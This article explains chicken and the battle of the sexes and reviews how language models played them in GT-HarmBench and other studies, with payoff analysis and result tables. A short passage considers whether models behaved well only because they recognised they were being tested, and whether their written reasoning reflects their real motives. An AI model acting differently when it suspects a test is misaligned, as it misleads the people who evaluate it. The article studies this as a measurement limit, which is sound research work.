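# How language models play chicken and the battle of the sexes

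## The two games and what it means to yield

Chicken and the battle of the sexes are two standard games in game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash. In the battle of the sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together but disagrees about where. Economists, biologists and political scientists have used these games to think about nuclear crises, animal fights and firms that must settle on a common technology.

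Companies now deploy language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as agents that act for a person or a firm, and two such agents can compete for the same thing. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for testing models, and uses chicken to represent brinkmanship and the battle of the sexes to represent the setting of standards. A model that swerves in such a test may look deferential. Judging whether it is requires the payoffs, which show what the model gives up by swerving and what swerving guards against.

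### One-shot games and their equilibria

Osborne (2000), in *An introduction to game theory*, defines a strategic game by its players, the actions available to each, and each player's preferences over the combinations of actions. The model leaves out time. Each player chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, and the choices count as simultaneous even if they are made hours apart. A one-shot game also has no later rounds, so the players cannot build a reputation, take revenge or agree to take turns.

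With two players and two actions each there are four possible outcomes, and a payoff table sets them out. One player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell holds two numbers, the row player's payoff first. A higher number stands for an outcome that the player likes better, and at this stage for nothing more. From payoffs of 1, 2 and 10, Osborne warns, one may conclude that the player prefers the third outcome to the second and the second to the first, but not that the second gap is bigger than the first. (That changes once players randomise. Averaging payoffs over chances only makes sense if the sizes of the gaps count.)

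A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Two players are in a Nash equilibrium when each is playing a best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing alone. The equilibrium is pure if both players choose one action with certainty, and mixed if they choose between actions at random, with set probabilities. A player who strictly prefers one action has no reason to randomise, so in a mixed equilibrium each player's probabilities must leave the other player indifferent between her two actions.

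An equilibrium can be a poor forecast of what strangers will do when they play a game once. Osborne assumes that players get their beliefs from long experience of the game, until they are sure how opponents behave. A player without that experience can reason flawlessly and still end up outside every equilibrium, especially in games like chicken and the battle of the sexes, which each have three equilibria and nothing to pick one out.

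### Chicken

Write *T* for the payoff from going straight against a player who swerves, *R* for what each player gets when both swerve, *S* for the payoff from swerving against a player who goes straight, and *P* for the crash. Chicken is any game in which *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*. The teaching text *Strategic games* uses the values 1, 0, −1 and −10, so that swerving alone costs a little face and the crash costs a great deal:

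| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the column player swerves, the row player earns 1 by going straight and 0 by swerving, so going straight is the best response. If the column player goes straight, the row player loses 1 by swerving and 10 by going straight, so swerving is the best response. Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the two pure equilibria are the cells in which exactly one player yields. Mutual swerving is safe and gives both players their second-best result, but it isn't an equilibrium because a driver who is confident that the other will swerve has a reason to go straight.

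According to EvoLudo, a tutorial site on evolutionary games, chicken differs formally from the better-known prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the two lowest payoffs, with *P* ranked above *S* in the dilemma. As a result, the tough action gives a higher payoff in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the other player does, but in chicken a player who is sure the other will be tough should back down.

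For the mixed equilibrium, suppose the other driver goes straight with probability *p*. Going straight then earns *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T* on average, and swerving earns *pS* + (1 − *p*)*R*. The two are equal when (1 − *p*)(*T* − *R*) = *p*(*S* − *P*), which gives

$$p = \frac{T-R}{(T-R)+(S-P)}$$

Here *T* − *R* is what a player gains by going straight against someone who swerves, and *S* − *P* is what she gains by swerving against someone who goes straight. With the payoffs in the table these are 1 and 9, so *p* is 10%. If two drivers each go straight 10% of the time, independently, both swerve in 81% of encounters, one yields to the other in 18%, and they crash in 1%. Each earns −0.1 on average, slightly less than the 0 each would get if both always swerved.

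The same 10% is also a threshold for belief, because a driver who thinks the other is more than 10% likely to go straight does better to swerve. With these payoffs, then, swerving is weak evidence of a deferential character, since an entirely selfish player with mild doubts would swerve too. If the crash payoff were −1,000 instead of −10, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and two players at the new mixed equilibrium would crash once in a million encounters on average. Interpreting a high rate of swerving in an experiment therefore requires knowing how bad the crash payoff was.

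Mutual swerving gives the two players the highest combined payoff only if its total, 2*R*, is at least *T* + *S*, the total when one player yields. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* works through a family of chicken games in which the lopsided outcome has the higher total for some payoffs and mutual swerving has it for others. In the table above the totals tie at 0, and they also often tie in the chicken scenarios that Cobben and colleagues used. They describe chicken as a game whose equilibrium is not the welfare optimum, which is true of the mixed equilibrium because it always carries some risk of a crash. When the totals tie, though, the pure equilibria also reach the highest total, so a pair of models can score perfectly on total payoff even if the same model yields every time.

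Chicken is named after the drivers' contest, in which whoever swerves is the coward. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to it in 1959, and the comparison has lasted. Biologists know the game as hawk-dove. John Maynard Smith and George Price published an early form of it in a 1973 paper on animal conflict. Two animals want the same resource, and a hawk fights for it while a dove gives way to a hawk. In the usual version, the resource is worth *V* and an escalated fight does harm *C*, with *C* larger than *V*. Two hawks average (*V* − *C*)/2 each, two doves get *V*/2 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets all of *V*. The formula for *p* then simplifies to *V*/*C*, so the equilibrium share of hawks falls as fights become more harmful relative to the value of the resource.

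Researchers who study the evolution of cooperation often call the game snowdrift and describe a chore instead of a collision. Snow blocks the road home for two people, and each can shovel or stay in the car. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* sets the value of getting home at *b* and the effort of clearing the road at *c*, which is less than *b*, and two shovellers split the work. Someone who stays in the car while the other shovels gets *b*. If both shovel, each gets *b* − *c*/2. Someone who shovels alone gets *b* − *c*, and if nobody shovels, both get 0. The payoffs again follow the order *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*, and the person who shovels alone is in the same position as the driver who swerves, although shovelling sounds helpful and swerving sounds cowardly.

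### The battle of the sexes

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced the battle of the sexes in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa know of no earlier appearance (*Expanding the educational message conveyed by the "Battle of the Sexes" game*, 2025). A man and a woman each choose between a prize fight and a ballet. He prefers the fight and she prefers the ballet, but both care more about going out together. Later authors looked for versions without the gender stereotype. A 1994 textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein uses a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert instead, and the name "Bach or Stravinsky" keeps the initials BoS.

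Let *a* be the payoff from a match on one's own preferred option, *b* the payoff from a match on the other player's, and 0 the payoff from a mismatch, with *a* > *b* > 0. To insist is to choose one's own preferred option, and to yield is to choose the other player's. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 7, and a row player who prefers Bach, the table is:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
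| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Each player's best response is to choose the same concert as the other, so both matches are pure equilibria. In each, one player has insisted and the other has yielded. The row player can argue that the other will give in, and so choose Bach, or argue equally well that the other will stand firm, and so choose Stravinsky. The other player can reason the same way, and if both act on the same argument, they go to different concerts.

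Suppose the other player insists with probability *q*. Insisting pays only when the other yields, so it earns (1 − *q*)*a* on average. Yielding pays only when the other insists, and earns *qb*. Setting the two equal gives

$$q = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

For 10 and 7 that is 10/17, or 58.8%. Two players who both insist at that rate match in just 48.4% of games (2 × 10/17 × 7/17). In 34.6% both insist, and each sits alone at the concert she likes. In the remaining 17.0% both yield, and each sits alone at the concert the other one likes. The average payoff is *ab*/(*a* + *b*), or 4.12. That is well below the 7 that the yielding player earns in a match. It is better to lose this argument outright than to settle it by two private acts of chance. (One public coin toss, the simplest correlated equilibrium, would bring each player 8.5 on average.)

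Luce and Raiffa's payoffs lead to the same conclusion. Each player gets 2 for their preferred match, 1 for the other match and −1 for any mismatch. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged and makes *a* 3 and *b* 2, so each player insists three times in five. In the original units, each player's expected payoff is 1/5, as Luzzati and colleagues report, which is less than the 1 they would get from their less favoured match.

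Luzzati and colleagues object that a man who prefers the fight should get something out of seeing it alone, yet in this table Luce and Raiffa give him no more for that than for sitting alone at the ballet. The objection bears on how often a player should insist. Luzzati and colleagues instead add the enjoyment of the company to the enjoyment of the event. If company is worth 5 and the favourite event 4, a player gets 9 when the two are together at her favourite, 5 when they are together at the other event, 4 when she is alone at her favourite, and 0 when she is alone at the other.

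Osborne remarks that the analysis stays the same if players aren't indifferent between the two events when alone. That holds for the pure equilibria in this example, but the mixed equilibrium changes a lot. Against a player who insists with probability *q*, insisting now earns 4*q* + 9(1 − *q*) and yielding earns 5*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 90%, so the players match in only 18% of games and both insist in 81%. If company is worth 3 instead of 5, less than the event itself, insisting earns more whatever the other player does, so the couple spend the evening apart and the game is no longer a battle of the sexes. Knowing that two people want to go out together and disagree about the concert therefore isn't enough to work out how often a sensible player insists, or even which game they are in.

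### When both players yield

The two formulas are the same once the battle of the sexes is written in chicken's notation. Insisting against a yielder gives *T* = *a*, yielding to an insister gives *S* = *b*, and both players get 0 if they both insist or both yield, so *R* = *P* = 0. Substituting these values into the chicken formula gives *a*/(*a* + *b*). The games differ in the rank of *R*, the payoff when both players yield, which is second-highest in chicken but tied for lowest in the battle of the sexes.

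If both players yield, the drivers in chicken get home safely, but the concertgoers in the battle of the sexes end up in different halls, each having given up the music she wanted. A language model that always yields would therefore never crash when playing chicken with a copy of itself, and would never match its copy's choice in the battle of the sexes. The same disposition would look exemplary in one table of results and hopeless in the other. Miscoordination, in which both players insist or both yield, includes mutual swerving as well as the crash, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether a game of chicken went badly.

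In chicken a player can limit her losses by swerving, because the worst that can then happen is *S*. The University of Pisa lecture slides *Algorithmic game theory* (2025) illustrate this with a hawk-dove table in which a hawk can lose 2 but a dove gets at least 0. Dove is therefore the security strategy, the choice with the best worst case. In the battle of the sexes with zeros for a mismatch, neither definite choice offers this protection, because insisting and yielding can both end in 0. At payoffs of 10 and 7, yielding is the better choice only if she puts the chance that the other player will insist above 58.8%. For swerving in the chicken table above, the threshold was 10%.

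Some standoffs fall between the two games. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, describes two drivers who approach a crossroads and can each slow down or keep their speed. If both keep their speed, they get the worst outcome, as in chicken. If both slow down, they still have to settle who goes first, which Sugden takes to be worse for both than if only one had slowed. The payoff order is *T* > *S* > *R* > *P*, where *R* is the payoff when both yield. Many encounters between software agents probably have this structure. When two agents both step back from the same task, they avoid a collision but leave the task undone.

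Game theorists often label the actions C and D, for cooperate and defect. In chicken, C means swerving. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* uses the same letters for the battle of the sexes, where C means choosing one's own preferred entertainment and D means giving it up. Under that labelling, a "cooperation rate" covering both games would count yielding in chicken and insisting in the battle of the sexes.

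## Chicken: how often models swerve

Language models usually swerve when they play chicken once. In the largest test, the chicken portion of GT-HarmBench, Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models 379 scenarios each. Nine of the models chose to swerve for both players in at least 90% of the scenarios. The other six varied widely, and the lowest rate was 27%, from Qwen3 8B, a small Alibaba model.

### How GT-HarmBench builds a standoff

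Cobben and colleagues started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks with 1,612 usable entries. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, picked out the 604 entries that involve several parties acting strategically and marked which of six standard games could describe each one. Most fitted several games, with an average of three. For each pairing of a risk with a game, GPT-5.1 then wrote a scenario. Each scenario has two first-person stories of about 300 words (one for each party), a short name for each action, and whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. The stories avoid game theory terms, and in the main test the models see the story without the payoffs.

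GPT-5.1 also graded the scenarios from 0 to 10 on realism and on fit with the intended game. Only those that scored at least 8 on both stayed in, which left 1,535 scenarios across the six games. Nearly all attempts at chicken passed (379 of 386), compared with about two-thirds for another game, the stag hunt (317 of 485). A separate program confirmed that the payoffs were in the right order in 378 of the 379 chicken scenarios. Two members of the research team read only 30 scenarios, five of them chicken, and named the game from the text alone. They agreed on 26 of the 30.

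One published scenario resembles chicken, although it isn't labelled as a particular game. The security chief of a payment processor discovers that someone has altered a ledger shared with a rival firm. If both firms report it, both pay fines and lose some revenue, but they can reconstruct the correct balances. If only one reports, it takes the blame and loses major clients to the other. If neither reports, the corrupted data may spread, and both could face catastrophic sanctions. Reporting is the equivalent of swerving, but most people would consider it right whatever the rival does. A model that reports may therefore be following a norm of honesty rather than yielding to the rival.

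The model answers one question for each role. It reads one party's story and chooses an action, then separately reads the other party's story and chooses again. The two choices together determine the outcome. Nobody tells the model who or what is on the other side, and the two "players" never interact, so a crash in these results means the model recommended aggression to both parties.

Cobben and colleagues describe the model as a third-party adviser to the person in the story, so its answers are recommendations. They leave tests of models that act for themselves to later work. A model that advises a minister to back down gives up nothing itself, and it may have learned that cautious advice is good advice.

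Each model answered each scenario once, with the usual randomness in its output. To measure the effect of that randomness, Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 scenarios, 50 of them chicken. Across all the games, 92% of the responses matched the most common outcome for their scenario. So if a model goes straight in 40% of scenarios, that is mostly because it fairly consistently goes straight in some and swerves in others, not because it chooses at random in each one.

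The models might also have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. A judge model looked for signs of this in reasoning samples from ten models and flagged one of the 478 samples from chicken. This is only partly reassuring, because the judge could find only suspicions that the models wrote down, and for five of the ten it saw only summaries of their reasoning.

### Why the scoring matters

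The same choices can score near 100% or near zero, depending on the measure. Cobben and colleagues use three measures of welfare and one of equilibrium, and mutual swerving does well on all three welfare measures but fails the equilibrium measure.

The Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the simplest to interpret. It ranks outcomes by the payoff of the worse-off player, who, in the previous section's notation, gets *R* when both swerve, *S* when only one swerves and *P* in a crash. Since *R* is the largest of these, mutual swerving always ranks highest, and a model's Rawlsian accuracy in chicken is the share of scenarios in which it swerved in both roles.

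Equilibrium accuracy counts only the outcomes in which exactly one player swerves, so mutual swerving does not count. Claude 4.5 Opus, an Anthropic model, has a Rawlsian accuracy of 0.97 and an equilibrium accuracy of 0.01 because it almost always swerves.

Utilitarian accuracy, the headline measure, is based on total payoff and is harder to interpret. Mutual swerving has the highest total in 61% of the chicken scenarios. In another 33% it ties with the outcome in which only one player yields, so both count as successes, and in the remaining 6% the one-sided outcome has the higher total. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, scores 0.54 on this measure, although it swerved in both roles in only 40% of scenarios. Because of the ties, it gets credit for many of the scenarios in which it told one party to swerve and the other to go straight.

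These ties also make the total-payoff (utilitarian) score in chicken depend heavily on the exact payoffs. GPT-5.1 made up those payoffs, and the definition of chicken fixes only their order. When Cobben and colleagues replaced the numbers at random while keeping their order, the best outcome changed in 67% of draws for chicken and never in the other games. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the problem is mainly with their absolute utilitarian scores. It doesn't affect the Rawlsian and equilibrium figures.

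### Results for the 15 models

The table combines the Rawlsian and equilibrium results. The last column is one minus their sum. It includes crashes and every scenario in which at least one answer was a refusal or didn't match an available action, so it is an upper limit on the crash rate.

| Model | Both swerve | Exactly one swerves | Remainder (crashes at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
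| GPT-5.2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
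| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| **Average** | **0.77** | **0.13** | **0.10** |

At most 5% of the top nine models' scenarios can have ended in a crash. The lower rows are harder to interpret, because small models more often give answers that the scoring program can't read.

Cobben and colleagues report every model's utilitarian accuracy over all six games twice, once counting unreadable answers as failures and once using only the scenarios in which both answers were readable. Comparing the two figures gives an estimate of how much of the remainder comes from unreadable answers. Grok 4.1 Fast scores 0.35 both ways, so its remainder of 21% is probably almost all crashes. Qwen3 8B scores 0.48 and 0.51, which implies that about 6% of its scenarios had an unreadable answer, so most of its 42% remainder should be crashes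 too. Qwen3 30B scores 0.33 and 0.43, which puts its unreadable share near 23%. If chicken is typical of the other games, well over half of this model's remainder could be unreadable answers.

A direct figure exists for six models that Cobben and colleagues used to test ways of improving outcomes. Before any intervention, these models crashed in 6% of chicken scenarios on average. (Some of the interventions, such as a promise from the other side to swerve, made crashes far more common.)

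Grok's results also show why a crash rate can't be worked out from a swerving rate alone. If all the remaining scenarios were crashes, Grok went straight in about 40% of its individual answers. If its two answers in each scenario were independent, one side would swerve and the other go straight in 48% of scenarios, and both would go straight and crash in 16%. The actual figures are 39% and at most 21%. Grok tends to give both sides the same recommendation, presumably because both stories describe the same situation and some feature of it makes aggression look attractive or foolish.

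The models didn't see the payoffs, but the limits on those payoffs allow a rough comparison between these rates and the mixed equilibrium. The payoffs are whole numbers between −10 and 10, so the gain from going straight against a swerver, *T* − *R*, is at least 1. The gain from swerving against someone who goes straight, *S* − *P*, is at most 18, which requires payoffs of 10, 9, 8 and −10. By the formula in the previous section, each player at the mixed equilibrium then goes straight with a probability of at least 1/19. Both players therefore swerve in at most 90% of games, and in fewer when the payoffs are less extreme.

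Eight models swerved in both roles more often than that. They played more cautiously than in any mixed equilibrium of these games, and their play isn't a pure equilibrium either, since both sides yield. Claude 4.5 Opus went straight in at most about 2.5% of its individual answers. An opponent who knew this and cared only about the benchmark's payoffs would do better on average by going straight against it. But the model had no such information about its own opponent, and even mild doubt can justify swerving.

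### Caution or goodwill

The prisoner's dilemma helps to separate two reasons for swerving, generosity and avoiding a crash, because self-interest can justify swerving in chicken but never cooperating in the dilemma. A model that swerves in chicken and also cooperates in the dilemma might be generous. If it swerves but defects in the dilemma, it is more likely to be avoiding the crash.

DeepSeek V3.2 cooperated in both of its answers in 8% of prisoner's dilemma scenarios, but swerved in both in 93% of chicken scenarios. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 18% and 95%. Deference is a poor explanation for why these two models swerve, since they rarely deferred when doing so had no selfish payoff.

 

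Claude 4.5 Opus's apparent generosity depends on the stories used to present the games. With the stories, it cooperated in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas and swerved in 97% of chicken games. Cobben and colleagues also ran 14 of the models on the bare payoff tables, with the actions labelled only "Action A" and "Action B". Opus then cooperated in none of the prisoner's dilemmas but kept swerving in chicken. GPT-5.2 did the same. Opus's utilitarian accuracy in chicken was 0.94, the score a model that always swerves would get, because one-sided yielding is strictly better in 6% of scenarios.

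A player who always uses the security strategy, the choice with the best worst case, would swerve in chicken and defect in the prisoner's dilemma, which matches both results. A player who weighs the payoffs against an unpredictable opponent would often make the same choices, and the two can't be distinguished with these data. Neither explanation for the swerving requires concern for the other player. The models also can't be swerving because they expect the other player to reason alike and choose the same action, since that would favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma too.

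The models' written reasoning fits this account. A judge model categorized the reasoning of four models (the two Claudes, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2), and the aim of preventing a catastrophe came up more often in chicken than in any other game. Written reasoning may leave out what drove a choice, so this is supporting evidence at best.

Neutral labels changed how often models swerved only a little on average, but some models shifted a lot. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the most aggressive models in the stories, swerved almost every time when it saw only the numbers. Exactly one side yielded in 2% of its games, down from 39%, and its utilitarian accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.92. Grok's aggressive recommendations therefore came from the stories rather than the structure of chicken.

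By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, usually didn't swerve, and its scores imply crashes in about three quarters of the bare games. This isn't good evidence of aggression, because the model may have chosen the same label each time regardless of the payoffs, and in chicken that label usually happened to be the aggressive one. Such a habit would also explain why it matched itself in every pure coordination game and picked the wrong action in every game where one action is best for everyone.

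### Affonso's ten-round games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including chicken and a high-stakes version of it. The models read the rules and payoffs in plain sentences. They chose between neutral letters, such as J and F, which changed from trial to trial, so words like "swerve" or "aggressive" could not influence their choices.

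The games were repeated, however. Most, apparently including chicken, ran for ten rounds, and the players knew the number of rounds and saw the full history. Sixteen models played one another, themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials of each pairing. The other nine, mostly larger, played only against the fixed strategies, once against each.

Affonso's main result for this part of the battery is that 20 of the 25 models had a risk-taking index below 0.09. The index pools four games, only two of which are chicken, so this doesn't imply a swerving rate above 91%. In the other two, signalling and cheap talk, one player sends information to another and nobody can crash. If the four games count equally, a model that took no risks in those two could go straight in 18% of its chicken rounds and have an index of 0.09. If every round counts equally, the chicken rate could be 27%, because the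 signalling and cheap talk games last 20 rounds each and would carry more weight.

Repetition is the other difficulty. A player who swerves in round six may be responding to a crash in round five, and two players can take turns going straight, which a one-shot game doesn't allow. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in none of the last ones, so an average over all ten rounds would describe neither. Affonso has published the round-by-round data, so readers could calculate a first-round rate for chicken.

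Despite those limits, the index agrees with GT-HarmBench on one point. Risk-taking was low for most models in Affonso's games, whereas rates of cooperation ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models seem to differ much less in how willing they are to gamble than in how cooperative they are. Affonso suggests this is because training discourages extreme outputs. A more ordinary explanation is that the payoffs in chicken can give both selfish and generous players good reason to swerve.

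### Single rounds between open-weight models

The third study is truly one-shot and gives a less uniform picture. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, paired ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, on a platform called OutplayArena. Each pair played a single round of chicken 300 times, with a fresh start each time. (A later part of the study used long series of rounds to test software that picks which model to send into a game. The figures here come from the single rounds.)

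Models from the same family behaved in opposite ways. IBM's Granite4.1 8B went straight (called "daring" in the study) in 96% of rounds, while the smaller 3B and larger 30B versions never did. Neither size nor developer explains the difference.

Mammadli and colleagues score each model's average payoff from 0 (a crash, the worst outcome) to 100 (going straight while the opponent swerves, the best). The two Granite models that always swerved scored highest, at 87.5 and 87.3, while Granite4.1 8B scored 69.6. Against this group of opponents, always swerving was therefore the highest-scoring policy tried, and even a purely selfish player would have had reason to adopt it.

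The same scale gives a crash rate for Granite4.1 8B, which scored either 100 or 0 whenever it dared. The 4% of rounds in which it swerved added at most 4 points to its average, so successful dares contributed between 65.6 and 69.6 points. It therefore won about 66% to 70% of all its rounds outright and crashed in roughly 26% to 30%, before allowing for sampling error. That is far more often than the leading models can have crashed in GT-HarmBench, and here two different models actually played each other.

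Llama 3.3 70B seems to have played differently in the two studies. In the GT-HarmBench stories, it swerved in both roles 90% of the time. On OutplayArena it earned 69.9, almost the same as Granite4.1 8B, which nearly always dared. Steady swerving earned about 87 against much the same opponents, so Llama probably dared in most rounds. Presenting the game as bare payoffs doesn't seem to explain the difference on its own, because Llama still mostly swerved on GT-HarmBench's unlabelled tables, although one-sided outcomes rose from 8% to 20%.

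The two tests differ in their wording, their payoffs and whether the model is advising someone or playing for itself. No experiment has varied these one at a time for this model. Until one does, a swerving rate from one set of prompts is a poor guide to what the same model will do under another. This applies most to the open-weight models. For the leading closed models, GT-HarmBench's stories and bare tables at least produce results in the same direction.

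## Battle of the sexes: insisting on the preferred option or giving way

In the battle of the sexes, two players fail to coordinate if they both insist on their preferred option or both give way, and language models often fail to coordinate. Cobben and colleagues found that the average model chose the same option for both sides in 47% of the 141 battle of the sexes scenarios in GT-HarmBench, with individual models ranging from 23% to 68%.

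Models also have a reputation for stubbornness in this game, largely because of a study of OpenAI's GPT-4. That study used ten rounds, so its best-known result is about taking turns, and only the first round is relevant to one-shot play.

### GPT-4 in a ten-round game

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play one another at 144 two-player, two-option games. The models did well in games that reward pure self-interest and worse in those that require coordination, so the team looked more closely at the battle of the sexes. An expanded version, published under the same title in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, covers GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B, and adds sessions with people.

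The payoffs were the same 10, 7 and 0 as in the concert example. Akata and colleagues described the four outcomes in plain sentences, called the options J and F, and told the models that the same two players would play ten rounds. From the second round on, the prompt also listed the earlier choices and payoffs. They set the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's output) to zero and accepted a single token as the answer, so the models could not reason in writing before they chose.

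The models played against one another and against three simple programs. Two of the programs each chose the same option every round. The third alternated, starting with the option the model preferred, because people who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns.

GPT-4 never took its turn to yield. Playing as the first player, it chose its preferred option in all ten rounds against the alternating program, and so matched in five of them and earned 50 points. Following the program's pattern would have earned it 85, from five rounds at 10 and five at 7. Selfishness can't explain this, since GPT-4 threw away 35 of its own points. (It still scored better on average in this game than the other players, because insisting pays against partners who give way.)

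Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 would alternate if they presented the game differently. They shuffled the order of the options, changed the letters that labelled them, replaced points with dollars or coins, and recast the game as a cooking competition and as a joint project. GPT-4 still failed to alternate. When they shifted the payoffs step by step from favouring one option to favouring the other, GPT-4 switched to whichever option gave it a higher payoff, so it was not just choosing a favourite letter.

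To check whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern, Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the alternating program's next move. It predicted correctly from the fifth round on when it was a player, and from the third when it read the record of the same game as an outside observer. GPT-4 could predict the alternation, but it didn't use those predictions when choosing its own moves.

Making the model predict before choosing, which Akata and colleagues call social chain-of-thought prompting, helped GPT-4 as the first player but not as the second. As the first player, GPT-4 began to alternate in the fifth round (the sixth in the preprint), and its rate of matching the alternating program rose from 50% to 80%. As the second player, it matched the program in only 30% of rounds with the new prompt, down from 50% without it.

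The sessions with people tested the same prompt. Each of 195 participants was randomly assigned to play either plain GPT-4 or the version that predicted first, for ten rounds of the battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. The instructions said that the other player could be a person or an artificial agent, though it was always GPT-4. In the battle of the sexes, people who faced the predicting version matched its choice more often and earned more. They were also more likely to believe that they had played a person. Scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not clearly differ between the two groups. Because these results are averages over ten rounds, it is unclear whether the prompt improved the opening choice, the later turn-taking or both.

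### What the opening round shows

The published rates still allow a fair reconstruction of the first round. That round has no history, so a model in a given seat gets the same prompt whoever its partner is. At zero temperature, it should give the same answer every time.

As the first player, GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round against several partners, so it must have started by insisting. As the second player, it never matched a program that always insisted, so it must have started by insisting in that role too. Two copies of GPT-4 would therefore have chosen different options in the first round. They matched in 60% of the ten rounds, apparently because the first player gave way in six.

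The predict-first prompt seems to have changed the second player's opening. GPT-4 as the second player matched an always-insisting program in all ten rounds, so it must have yielded in the first. The first player still opened by insisting. When two copies played each other with this prompt, both chose the first player's favourite in every round. This was efficient but unequal, with the first player scoring 100 points and the second 70.

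The two players' payoffs are mirror images, so they don't determine who should yield. But the players' prompts differ. In the published example, the option listed first is the first player's favourite and the second player's less preferred one. A trivial difference like this is enough for two players to coordinate if both respond to it in the same way.

Llama 2 70B is the crudest example. It chose the same option in every round whichever player it was, so it always insisted as the first player and always gave way as the second. Two copies of it matched 100% of the time. It was probably just repeating a letter, though someone who saw its games in only one role would think it stubborn or submissive. Akata and colleagues left several smaller open models out of the main experiments because those models picked the first option listed more than 95% of the time, whatever it was.

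GPT-4 insisted on its preferred option both times, and this is better evidence of a real preference because its choice changed when the payoffs changed. But the result covers only one old model answering without written reasoning. The opening round of a ten-round game also differs somewhat from a one-shot game, because a player who expects nine more rounds can insist at first to teach the partner to yield.

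### Why independent players match at most half the time

Suppose two players each insist with probability *p*, and neither has any information about what the other will do. They match when exactly one of them insists. The chance that the first insists and the second yields is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so

$$\text{match rate} = 2p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

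The squared term can't be negative, so the match rate never exceeds 50%, and it reaches 50% only when each player insists half the time. If both players insist 90% of the time, or both insist 10% of the time, they match in 18% of games. Letting *p* vary between scenarios doesn't raise this limit, as long as both players have the same *p* within each scenario, because the match rate is at most 50% in every scenario and therefore on average.

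To beat 50%, the two players must insist at different rates. Let *m* be the average of their two probabilities of insisting and *g* the gap between them. Working through the same two cases gives

$$\text{match rate} = 2m(1-m) + \frac{g^2}{2}$$

The first part is the old formula, which cannot exceed 50%. The second part is the gain from the players treating their roles differently. If one player always insists and the other always yields, *m* is 50%, *g* is 100%, and they match every time.

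Players who can't talk can only create such a gap through a cue that both interpret the same way. The cue could be the order of the options, a difference in role (the larger firm goes first, say), or something in the story that makes one option look like the obvious choice. It points both players to the same option, and because only one of them prefers that option, following the cue means that one insists and the other yields. A feature that makes both players more likely to insist, or both more likely to yield, doesn't create a gap. High stakes might have either effect, but they would move *p* for both players and leave the 50% ceiling in place.

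The limit applies particularly well to GT-HarmBench because the model answers for each party separately, so the two choices are independent once the two stories are fixed. A match rate reliably above 50% therefore shows that the model treated the two sides differently in at least some scenarios.

### Match rates in GT-HarmBench

Scoring is simpler here than in chicken. Both matching outcomes give the same total payoff and any mismatch gives less, so utilitarian accuracy is the share of scenarios in which the two choices match.

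The table also gives each model's match rate in the benchmark's 180 pure coordination scenarios, where both sides want to match and neither cares which option they match on.

| Model | Match rate, battle of the sexes | Match rate, pure coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
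| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.40 | 0.67 |
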